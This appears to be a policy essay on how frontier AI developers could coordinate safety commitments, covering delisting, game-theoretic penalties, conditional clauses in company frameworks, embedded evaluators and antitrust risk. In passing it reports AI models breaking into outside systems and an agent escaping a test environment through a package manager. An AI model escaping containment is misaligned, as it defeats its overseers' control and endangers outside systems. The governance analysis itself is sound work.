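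INPO treats its findings about individual plants as confidential, and it did not rely on a public list for its influence. That influence came partly from people who could act on the findings. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, say that INPO twice passed its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator. The regulator could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. A plant manager who ignored INPO therefore risked action by the regulator as well as embarrassment in front of colleagues.

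Insurance may have added to the pressure. US nuclear liability law in effect makes plant owners insure one another, so each can lose money through another's accident. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and is scathing about the government regulator, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, owners had to join in practice, even though membership was formally voluntary.

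It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because Rees's account is a case study with no comparison group and the government also had good reason to watch plants more closely after Three Mile Island. The industry also had advantages that AI developers lack. There were few companies, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that spent an extra month on repairs did not lose its customers to a faster rival. The feature most worth copying is that private findings could reach someone with the power to stop operations. An AI scheme could have a written rule requiring the panel to report serious unresolved failings to a named government body. Participants would have to accept this rule when they joined, because few would agree to it once they were under investigation.

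### Suppliers that stay outside

Removal and referral work only on companies that have joined. Companies that make DNA to order have had the same problem since several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members compare orders with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check customers' identities, to prevent people from simply buying the parts of a deadly virus. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, which would leave about 20% outside it.

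That figure overstates the protection. Most customers would cause no harm whichever company they used. A customer with bad intentions who is refused can keep trying other suppliers until they find one that doesn't screen. Suppliers outside the consortium also save the cost of screening, which may let them charge less.

The misuse of AI models is a weakest-link problem of the same kind. Organisers should therefore worry most about developers who have not joined when a practice is meant to keep something from a determined person, and less when it is meant to prevent accidents in testing.

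A scheme cannot delist a company that never joined, but buyers can still refuse to buy from it. In 2024 the US government published a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. A 2025 executive order called for officials to revise or replace the framework, so suppliers could not count on that pressure lasting.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) uses an economic model to study the same problem among countries. It finds that without penalties on countries that stay out, the only stable climate agreements are those that achieve very little, but that small trade penalties on outsiders could sustain a large coalition. Developers cannot impose tariffs, so penalties on those that stay out would have to come from the companies and governments they deal with.

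### Who could make membership matter

Cloud and chip suppliers have the most direct power over developers, because nobody can train a frontier model without very many specialised chips. A cloud provider could require its biggest AI customers to stay on the list and refuse new computing work from any that did not. A chip maker has less power after a sale, since it cannot easily take the chips back. But these suppliers would be turning away some of their largest customers, and they are not neutral. Google sells cloud services and also develops frontier models, while Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in developers. Google would gain a commercial advantage by cutting off a rival, so it should act only on the decision of an independent panel.

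Insurers could charge unlisted developers more or refuse to cover them. Unlike most other gatekeepers, insurers would have a financial reason to check whether the practices reduce accidents. However, they need a record of past losses to set prices, and the record for AI agents is very short. The richest developers may also be able to bear their own losses without insurance.

Large customers have exerted this kind of pressure in the chemical industry. In *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs*, Holtmaat, Adolph and Prakash studied how Responsible Care spread between countries. A country's chemical association was more likely to adopt the programme when the country's main export customers were in countries that supported such practices. Dependence on world markets alone did not make adoption more likely. The study measured whether associations joined, not whether production became cleaner,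 so it shows only that customers can increase membership. In AI, a bank or hospital group could insist on a contract that lets it leave without penalty if the developer loses its listing.

Some trade associations have made their codes a condition of doing business with their members. The US chemical distributors' code required members to stop dealing with customers whose practices were inconsistent with it. AI developers could likewise refuse to use a testing company that had not joined the scheme. This would be easier than refusing to deal with one another, because testing companies depend on developers for work.

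Governments can exert similar pressure when they buy AI services. Mitch and colleagues describe a system in which developers would need authorisation before US agencies could use their models, with stricter security requirements for more sensitive uses. They rate both the likely compliance and the resulting security as "medium", because a developer could avoid the requirements by giving up federal business. Both ratings are still higher than those they give a certification scheme that the industry runs alone. An agency could also accept a place on an industry list as part of the evidence, if somebody independent had checked the listing.

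### How encryption spread across the web

The history of encrypted web connections suggests that several kinds of pressure may be needed at once. Encryption stops others on the network from reading or altering what passes between a visitor and a website. The standard for it was ready in 2000, but for years most sites that used it did so because they took payments and the card industry required it. Bucknall and colleagues report that half of the most popular websites still did not use encryption by default in 2017. Site owners had to buy a certificate and install it, which was difficult, and they lost very little by leaving their visitors unprotected.

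Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with the widespread use of encryption on the web. Let's Encrypt made certificates cheaper and easier to obtain, browsers began to warn people when a connection was not secure, and the US government required all federal websites to support encryption by the end of 2016. These changes overlapped, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

An AI scheme could imitate the cheaper certificates by giving participants free software that tests whether an environment can reach the internet. A government could follow the federal example by applying the minimum practices to its own AI testing.

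The browser warnings would be harder to copy. They served as a participant list that people saw when it mattered, without having to look for it. A browser can check a connection in a fraction of a second, but no software on a customer's computer can check whether a developer isolated its tests last month. A cloud marketplace could display a developer's listing beside its models, but the notice would be only as reliable as the inspection behind it.

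### What delisting would cost today

Delisting would probably cost a frontier developer little at present, unless a major customer, supplier or insurer had agreed in advance to act on it. Suppose a developer has annual sales of $10 billion and a required precaution would cost it two weeks of sales, or about $385 million. If delisting drives away customers worth 1% of sales for one year, the developer loses $100 million, so skipping the precaution is cheaper. Delisting would have to cost nearly 4% of a year's sales to make taking the precaution the cheaper choice, or about 15% if the developer had only a one-in-four chance of getting caught. These numbers are invented, and a delay may postpone sales rather than destroy them, but bad publicity alone seems unlikely to cost that much.

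Customers may also have few alternatives to a delisted developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each had models break into outside systems in 2026, so a business that refused to use any developer with such an incident would have had to do without most of the leading models. Delisting would work better when only one developer falls short than when most share the same failing.

News of a delisting could still have serious effects. Regulators might open an investigation, and a court might treat the panel's findings as evidence of negligence. Employees who joined the company because of its stated concern for safety might leave. These effects are hard to predict, and they would hurt a developer that needs to raise money or win a government contract more than one with secure funding. Organisers who want a dependable penalty should get at least one large buyer or supplier to commit to using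 the list before it opens.

Some developers seem willing to accept penalties stronger than bad publicity. In 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for a body that would set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum that would use access to models and markets as leverage. A company that lost its certification under such a plan could lose business in whole countries.

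### Whether incumbents would shut out smaller firms

Critics of those plans object that certification would protect the companies proposing it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to handle a demanding process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. The objection becomes more serious as membership becomes more valuable, because a small company left off the list could fail if cloud providers and government buyers dealt only with listed companies.

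A few companies already hold most of the power in one industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation, which has overseen the Model Context Protocol since December 2025. The foundation gives each "platinum" member a seat on its governing board and allows no more than eight such members. The same eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have held those seats since it opened. All the "gold" members share one seat, and the lower tiers have none. A company without a seat can still use the protocol, so the cap limits its influence but not its access to the market. If a safety scheme had a similar cap and large buyers required membership, an excluded company could lose market access as well as influence.

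Supporters of a scheme can reply that a small company's accident may hurt outsiders as much as a large one's, so exempting companies by size would leave dangers uncovered. The scheme could reduce the burden on small companies without lowering the standard by charging fees in proportion to revenue, providing free testing tools, and letting a small company meet a requirement in a different way if an assessor agreed that the protection was equal. A start-up that only adapts existing models for accountants would fall below the capability threshold and have no obligations under the scheme.

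This addresses the complaint about cost better than the one about control. Large developers could still write practices that match their own systems, or take a year to consider a rival's application. To prevent this, the scheme should publish its entry criteria and admit any company that meets them, with a fixed time limit for decisions and appeals heard by people the incumbents did not appoint. Smaller participants would also need votes on changes to the practices. These protections should be in place before any cloud provider or government relies on the list, because the incumbents will have less reason to agree to them once they can gain from keeping rivals off it.

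## Making each commitment depend on the others

Delisting takes effect after a company has broken its promise. Before that, each developer has to decide whether to make the promise while its competitors are not bound by it, and what to do if a competitor joins but later stops complying. Organisers can link the developers' promises in four ways. The clauses below apply each one to the same duty, checking that a test environment is isolated before agents run in it.

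| Form | The clause in plain words |
|---|---|
| Unilateral promise with an invitation | We will check every test environment from January 1, and we invite other developers to do the same. |
| Threshold commitment | We will start checking once four of the six developers named here have signed. |
| Promise with a lapse clause | We will check every environment for as long as the other named developers do. |
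| Mutual agreement with penalties | All of us will check, and any company that an independent panel finds to have skipped a check will forfeit its deposit. |

A **unilateral promise** needs no negotiation and takes effect at once. But the company bears the burden even if no one follows, and a competitor can ignore the promise or claim to match it with something weaker. Anthropic's Dario Amodei believes that a good example can spread through recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effects are usually good but suspects that some candidates name the practice only to seem a good fit.

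A **threshold commitment** protects a company from having to act alone, but it may never take effect, in which case the companies that signed get credit for a promise that required nothing of them. If every named developer has to sign, any one of them can block the scheme. The clause also covers only how the duty begins, not what happens if a participant stops complying a year later.

A lapse clause releases companies from the commitment if another company later defaults, so careful companies don't have to keep it alone. But a single default, or a mistaken report of one, can release everybody. A company that wants to stop also has a reason to look for faults in its competitors.

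Only a mutual agreement with penalties gives a company a reason to keep its promise when it would otherwise gain by breaking it. This kind of agreement is also the hardest to set up. Somebody has to determine whether a company has broken its promise, and the companies have to put up the money in advance. They may not agree to a deposit large enough to influence their behavior. If the forfeited money goes to the other participants, they gain by accusing each other.

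### When an exchange of promises is enough

In the two-firm model of shared risk, a threshold commitment is enough when protection costs 9, because at that cost each firm prefers to protect itself if the other does. Neither firm has to act until both have signed, so a firm that signs while the other refuses is no worse off than before.

The firms could also both protect without a formal agreement if they trusted each other enough. Protection is worth 10 to a firm if the other protects and 8 if it does not, so a firm that thinks the other is 50% likely to protect gains 9 on average, which just covers the cost of 9. If protection cost 9.5, the firm would need to be 75% sure that the other would protect.

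*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists trust as one of five conditions that make cooperation between developers more likely. The others are shared upside, shared downside, low exposure and low advantage. The table applies them to the two firms.

| Condition | What it means for a firm | If protection costs 9 | If protection costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
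| High trust | It expects the other firm to protect | It must be at least 50% sure | No amount of trust is enough |
| Shared upside and shared downside | It does much better if both protect than if neither does | Better by 19 | Better by 16 |
| Low exposure | It loses little by protecting alone | Loses 1 | Loses 4 |
| Low advantage | It gains little by being the only one not to protect | Loses 1 | Gains 2 |

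Askell and her colleagues recommend correcting mistaken beliefs that make cooperation harder, such as that developers can safely ignore the risks or that their interests conflict more than they do. It also helps if each company knows that the others understand the benefits of cooperating. That could be all two firms need when protection costs 9. When it costs 12, a firm still saves 2 by breaking its promise, however well both firms understand the benefits.

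### Making a broken promise expensive

If protection costs 12 and cheating is always punished, a penalty of more than 2 makes keeping the promise cheaper than breaking it. If a cheating firm has only a one-in-four chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than 8.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied penalties with evolutionary game theory, which examines how strategies spread when successful ones attract imitators. Developers in their model can act independently or make a binding agreement to act safely, with sanctions from other developers or an institution for those who break it. In every scenario they considered where the race to dominate a field was short, this arrangement benefited society. They present it as a way to avoid the harm excessive regulation can do.

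The study is a good argument for adding penalties to voluntary promises, but it is theoretical. Real developers would first have to create the binding agreements and sanctions that are already available in the model. Its results have little bearing on promises that a company can break without penalty.

Firms that deal with each other repeatedly may not need an outside penalty. Suppose they choose each period whether to protect themselves, and each promises to do so until the other stops, after which neither will ever do so again. Let d be the weight a firm puts on the next period. If d is 0.9, a cost of 10 next period matters as much as a cost of 9 today.

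A firm that breaks its promise saves 2 now. From the next period on, it has an expected cost of 28 instead of 12, so it loses 16 every time. The total of those future losses, in today's terms, is 16d + 16d² + 16d³ and so on, which adds up to 16d/(1 − d). The firm will keep its promise if this is at least 2:

2 ≤ 16d/(1 − d), so 2 − 2d ≤ 16d, so d ≥ 1/9

Almost any company cares that much about its future. But this assumes that the other firm notices at once. If a firm can hide its defection for four periods, it saves 2 in each of them and does not start to lose 16 until the fifth. The condition becomes:

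2(1 − d⁴)/(1 − d) ≤ 16d⁴/(1 − d), so d⁴ ≥ 1/9, so d ≥ 0.58 approximately

If it can hide the defection for twelve periods, d must be at least 0.83. Detection could easily be slow in practice. Anthropic took about three months to discover the first break-in by its own models, and its competitors had no access to the records.

A company would rarely put a weight as low as 0.58 on next month out of ordinary impatience for profits, but it could if it believed the race would soon be over. Suppose a developer sees an even chance that one company will gain a permanent lead before the next period, after which nobody's promises will matter. The developer can then put a weight of at most 0.5 on that period. It would still keep its promise if its rival would notice a breach immediately, but not if it could hide the breach for four periods. Cooperation that depends on future dealings is therefore weakest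 among companies that expect the most dramatic progress.

### Whether the threat makes sense

The repeated-game result relies on a threat to abandon precautions. The threat is credible when precautions cost 12, because a firm whose rival has stopped taking them saves 4 by stopping too. But carrying out the threat raises the two firms' combined expected cost from 42 to 56, not counting any harm to outsiders. With more than two developers, it also increases the danger to those that have kept their promises.

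The threat to stop if a rival stops is not believable for the most worthwhile precautions. When protection costs 7, a firm whose rival stops still has an expected cost of 27 with protection and 28 without it. Carrying out the threat would therefore raise the firm's own expected cost, and the rival knows that.

Threatening to drop precautions if another company does so is useless after a catastrophe. No company can make up for a disaster by becoming careless in return, and dropping precautions would not recover a stolen model. If the disaster ends the competition, there are also no future dealings to lose. The threat can deter a breach only if other companies are likely to discover the breach before it causes serious harm, so it is a poor basis for practices meant to prevent rare and irreversible harm.

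Participants can instead keep their own precautions and withdraw something else that the defaulter values:

- **Information.** The defaulter could stop receiving joint research or shared testing tools. The others should continue to send urgent warnings about security flaws, since withholding them would make a careless company more dangerous.
- **Access.** It could lose the use of shared test environments or computing capacity.
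- **Contracts.** Suppliers and customers could suspend their business with it until it complied.

The withdrawal doesn't have to hurt the defaulter much. Suppose d is 0.9, the breach stays hidden for four periods, and the other firm continues to protect itself throughout. Breaking the promise is no longer worthwhile if the defaulter loses a little over 3 from the withdrawal in every later period. Dropping precautions would hurt the defaulter much more, but would also cause more accidents.

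Companies may hesitate to withdraw benefits because they would lose business themselves. As with delisting, an independent panel should decide when a breach justifies withdrawing benefits and how long the withdrawal should last.

### Conditional clauses in company frameworks

Some developers already have safety frameworks under which part of what they do depends on their competitors. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has the most detailed provisions of this kind. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic expects to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

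For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends much more for the whole industry than it promises to do on its own. It recommends that every developer of such AI make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing its models. It says this would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's scale. Its own promises are to do ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish risk reports. These are substantial duties, but a company could do all of this without reaching the recommended level of security.

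Anthropic also sets out three commitments that depend on competitors and use the term "highly capable". Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
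| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match the result, but will not necessarily delay |

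The second commitment is the reverse of a lapse clause, because it makes Anthropic do more when others are careful. But it requires evidence about all the relevant competitors, so one careless company prevents it from applying. If several developers are close together and one has weak safeguards, neither of the first two commitments requires Anthropic to delay, even though competitive pressure is likely to be strongest then. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, which leaves the decision to the company.

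These clauses may soon matter. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for a dramatic acceleration in progress. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) says the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Crossing the threshold would not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay, because the first two commitments also depend on the state of its competitors. Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to be sure which situation it is in.

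OpenAI wrote a more conventional lapse clause into the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and that adjusting its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

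Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is less specific. It says the company's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones, because some measures protect society only if all relevant organisations take them. The company names no event that would release it and no procedure it would have to follow. An outsider could check whether OpenAI had announced an adjustment, but would struggle to tell whether Google DeepMind was relying on its condition.

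Shared rules could also make some precautions cheaper. Anthropic suggests that developers in a credible safety regime would not need to guard their model weights against one another. Having fewer attackers to guard against would lower each company's security costs, and an exchange of promises might then be enough.

### Two readings of the lapse clause

Defenders of these provisions consider them realistic about competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet. A strict promise can also encourage a company to deceive itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing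 so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Critics say that making commitments conditional lets developers follow the least careful firm. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. This slightly overstates the change, because Anthropic may still choose to stop but no longer promises to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but believes that it broke promises people had relied on and made future coordination between developers harder.

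The two-firm model supports both readings. At a cost of 12, a firm that keeps its promise after its rival stops has an expected cost 4 higher than if it stopped too, so it may be unrealistic to expect it to continue forever. But stopping lowers its own expected cost by 4 while adding 18 to its rival's. A careful developer that copies a careless one endangers others in the same way.

A lapse clause can also release companies much too early. In the example with five developers, suppose protection costs 7. If one developer stops, protection is still worth 8 to each of the other four, so they have good reason to continue. Its value falls below the cost, to 6.4, only when a second developer stops. A clause that released everyone after the first default would end a scheme that still benefited the remaining companies.

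A lapse clause for an expensive precaution is therefore reasonable if it is narrow. It should cover only the practice that the competitor has dropped and leave a minimum level of protection in place. The company should have to publish its evidence, give notice and resume the practice when the competitor does. OpenAI's clause has some of these features. Anthropic has a different safeguard. If it justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other developers' models make the danger unavoidable, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report, which must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors.

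At both companies, however, the people who decide whether the condition has been met work for the company or oversee it, and they can also change the condition. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, though it described many of the changes as clarifications. In a second post, Mowshowitz calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can alter it at any time. Competitors cannot safely rely on such a promise when making their own. A shared scheme could fix the wording for all participants and let an independent panel decide when a lapse had occurred.

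### The pledges on embedded evaluators

The clearest recent example of a unilateral promise with an invitation began on September 12, 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. He thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. He proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises:

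1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside the company, access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said that some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

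Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do it too, and used the phrase "employee-like access". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the call to pace development. But Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, and companies could hold back new capabilities from the public instead.

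Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. The choice was open to objection because the two companies already had a joint business group and Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

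Anthropic then gave six METR researchers access much closer to what Amodei had described. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside assessment at the company, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The terms differ from Anthropic's in several ways:

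| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Models, data and records chosen for each assessment, with no access to the company's internal messages |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo and Transluce work with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and assessors can ask to speak to others |
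| Publication | Anthropic cannot block publication, but can ask METR to remove narrow kinds of information | Apollo will publish two reports, but Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The OpenAI assessments are also short. Apollo's will last four months. Transluce's first will last six weeks, though OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with another of about eight weeks. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main task Amodei had in mind for embedded evaluators.

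In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That answer is fair, though incomplete, and Anthropic also says the standards are unsettled. But a worker who could talk only to approved colleagues and could not read the company's messages would hardly have an employee's access. So far, OpenAI's offer is useful but falls short of what Altman promised.

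Anthropic's example may not have caused OpenAI to act. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord. It was also under pressure over the Hugging Face break-in, and Mowshowitz notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. The invitation may have influenced OpenAI's plans, but it gave Anthropic no way to insist on an equal commitment. A threshold agreement could have settled in advance who chose the assessors, whom they could interview and what they could publish. However, Anthropic might then have waited months for its competitors before admitting METR.

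When Amodei called for the slowdown, METR was already examining the pace of work at Anthropic under a separate arrangement. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, ranging from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, but it does not suggest that Anthropic had begun to slow.

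Anthropic took a more expensive step on November 30 that, unlike the September call, did not depend on what any competitor did. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next one by six weeks, until January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier, so it could afford the delay better than most companies.

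Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement a few hours later. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that they proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Such limits would be much harder to check than a six-week delay. Amodei no longer expected invitations to be enough. He wrote that only a law could ensure widespread compliance, and he wanted federal legislation to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer.

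## Keeping the agreement lawful and giving it legal backing

A shared safety commitment is an agreement between competitors, and competition law forbids many such agreements, whatever the intentions behind them.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some, such as agreements to fix prices or cut output, without considering whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against benefits to it. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its loss. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, including by limiting technical development. It exempts agreements that bring progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit and restrict competition no more than necessary. The European Commission can fine a company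 up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### What rivals can agree on

An agreement on a safety procedure carries the least antitrust risk. For example, developers could each promise to check that a test environment is isolated before AI agents run in it. Each company would still decide alone what to build, when to release it and what to charge. A US court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the benefits would be easy to explain.

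An agreement to **delay or limit products** is much riskier. If the same developers promised not to release new models before March, they would be agreeing directly on what customers can buy. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that promises to slow development can look like agreements to restrict output or innovation. Good motives may not make such an agreement lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court would not consider whether competition itself was harmful.

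Careless drafting can turn a procedure into a delay. "Wait 90 days before release" sets a timetable, whereas "complete these four checks before release" lets an efficient company finish sooner. The rule should also say that participants may do more than the minimum. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement. Members of an AI scheme could likewise turn its minimum into a maximum by privately agreeing not to exceed it.

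An agreement to shun a non-member is also risky, though such agreements give a participant list much of its power. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a maker of gas burners claimed that a trade association had unfairly refused its product a seal of approval and that gas companies would not supply gas to unapproved burners. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. But in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. By that reasoning, delisting a developer is fairly safe while the list is only a source of information. It becomes riskier if the large cloud providers agree to refuse service to anyone not on the list, so each provider should decide separately how to use the list.

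Courts generally accept that competitors may set standards together, but they look closely at the process. Before one vote on the US electrical code, makers of steel conduit recruited new members to the standards body to keep plastic conduit out of the code. The Supreme Court upheld the case against them in *Allied Tube* (1988). The EU's guidelines say that a standard will normally be lawful if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, access to the standard is fair and nobody has to comply. A minimum-practice commitment fails the last condition because its members agree to comply. This does not make it illegal, but its organisers would need to be ready to show that it does little harm to competition.

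### The lawsuit over "pacing"

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in Northern California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, and that this makes a subscription worth less.

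The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the essay on the day it appeared. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described intense pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global slowdown of automated AI development. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to the companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint".

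The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On November 16, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let it separate. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether anyone had broken the law. The law firm Crowell & Moring refers to "suits", but the press coverage describes only this one.

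The claim looks difficult to win. Plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and US courts usually dismiss complaints that show only companies behaving alike. Three executives praising a fourth's essay is weak evidence that their companies agreed on a joint plan, and Musk himself doubted that research would slow. The subscribers would also have to show what they lost, even though METR estimated that Anthropic was speeding up. But the developers had been talking in private. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. If the case goes far enough that the companies must hand over documents, the records of those talks will matter much more than the public statements.

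Even a weak case can discourage cooperation because the possible damages are so large. If ten million subscribers each pay $240 a year and lose 5% of the value, their total loss is $120 million, which the court would triple to $360 million. Each defendant could be liable for the whole sum, with no right to recover a share from the others. A company that stays out avoids that risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave liability and competition as reasons for not joining the call to slow down (Constantin, 2026, *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*), and Meta is not a defendant.

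### Safeguards, guidance and an exemption

Organisers can reduce the risk through the way they run the scheme. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* recommends defining the cooperation narrowly, limiting exchanges of commercially sensitive information, leaving each company to make its own decisions and considering who might be excluded. In practice, a neutral convener should hold the meetings, with a published agenda, minutes and a competition lawyer present. It should also publish draft practices for comment. The open admission rules that protect small firms would also help reduce the risk.

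Incident notices need particular care because they can reveal a company's release plans to competitors along with useful technical information. An example is "We have stopped training our next model until January because an agent escaped through a package manager." The company could send the full notice to the convener, which would pass on only the weakness and the repair.

Companies can also ask the authorities for reassurance. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, and a 2015 statute added formal protection. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that a draft AI bill would extend that statute through fiscal 2035. According to Mondaq, the Justice Department has considered updating its guidance, and Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, promised a meeting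 to any frontier developer with a concern. A company can request a "business review letter", which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. But Just Security notes that these reviews often take months, which is too slow during an incident.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether they need a government waiver. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that work could begin without one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They may disagree partly because Amodei wanted limits on the pace of development, while OpenAI was talking about safety discussions.

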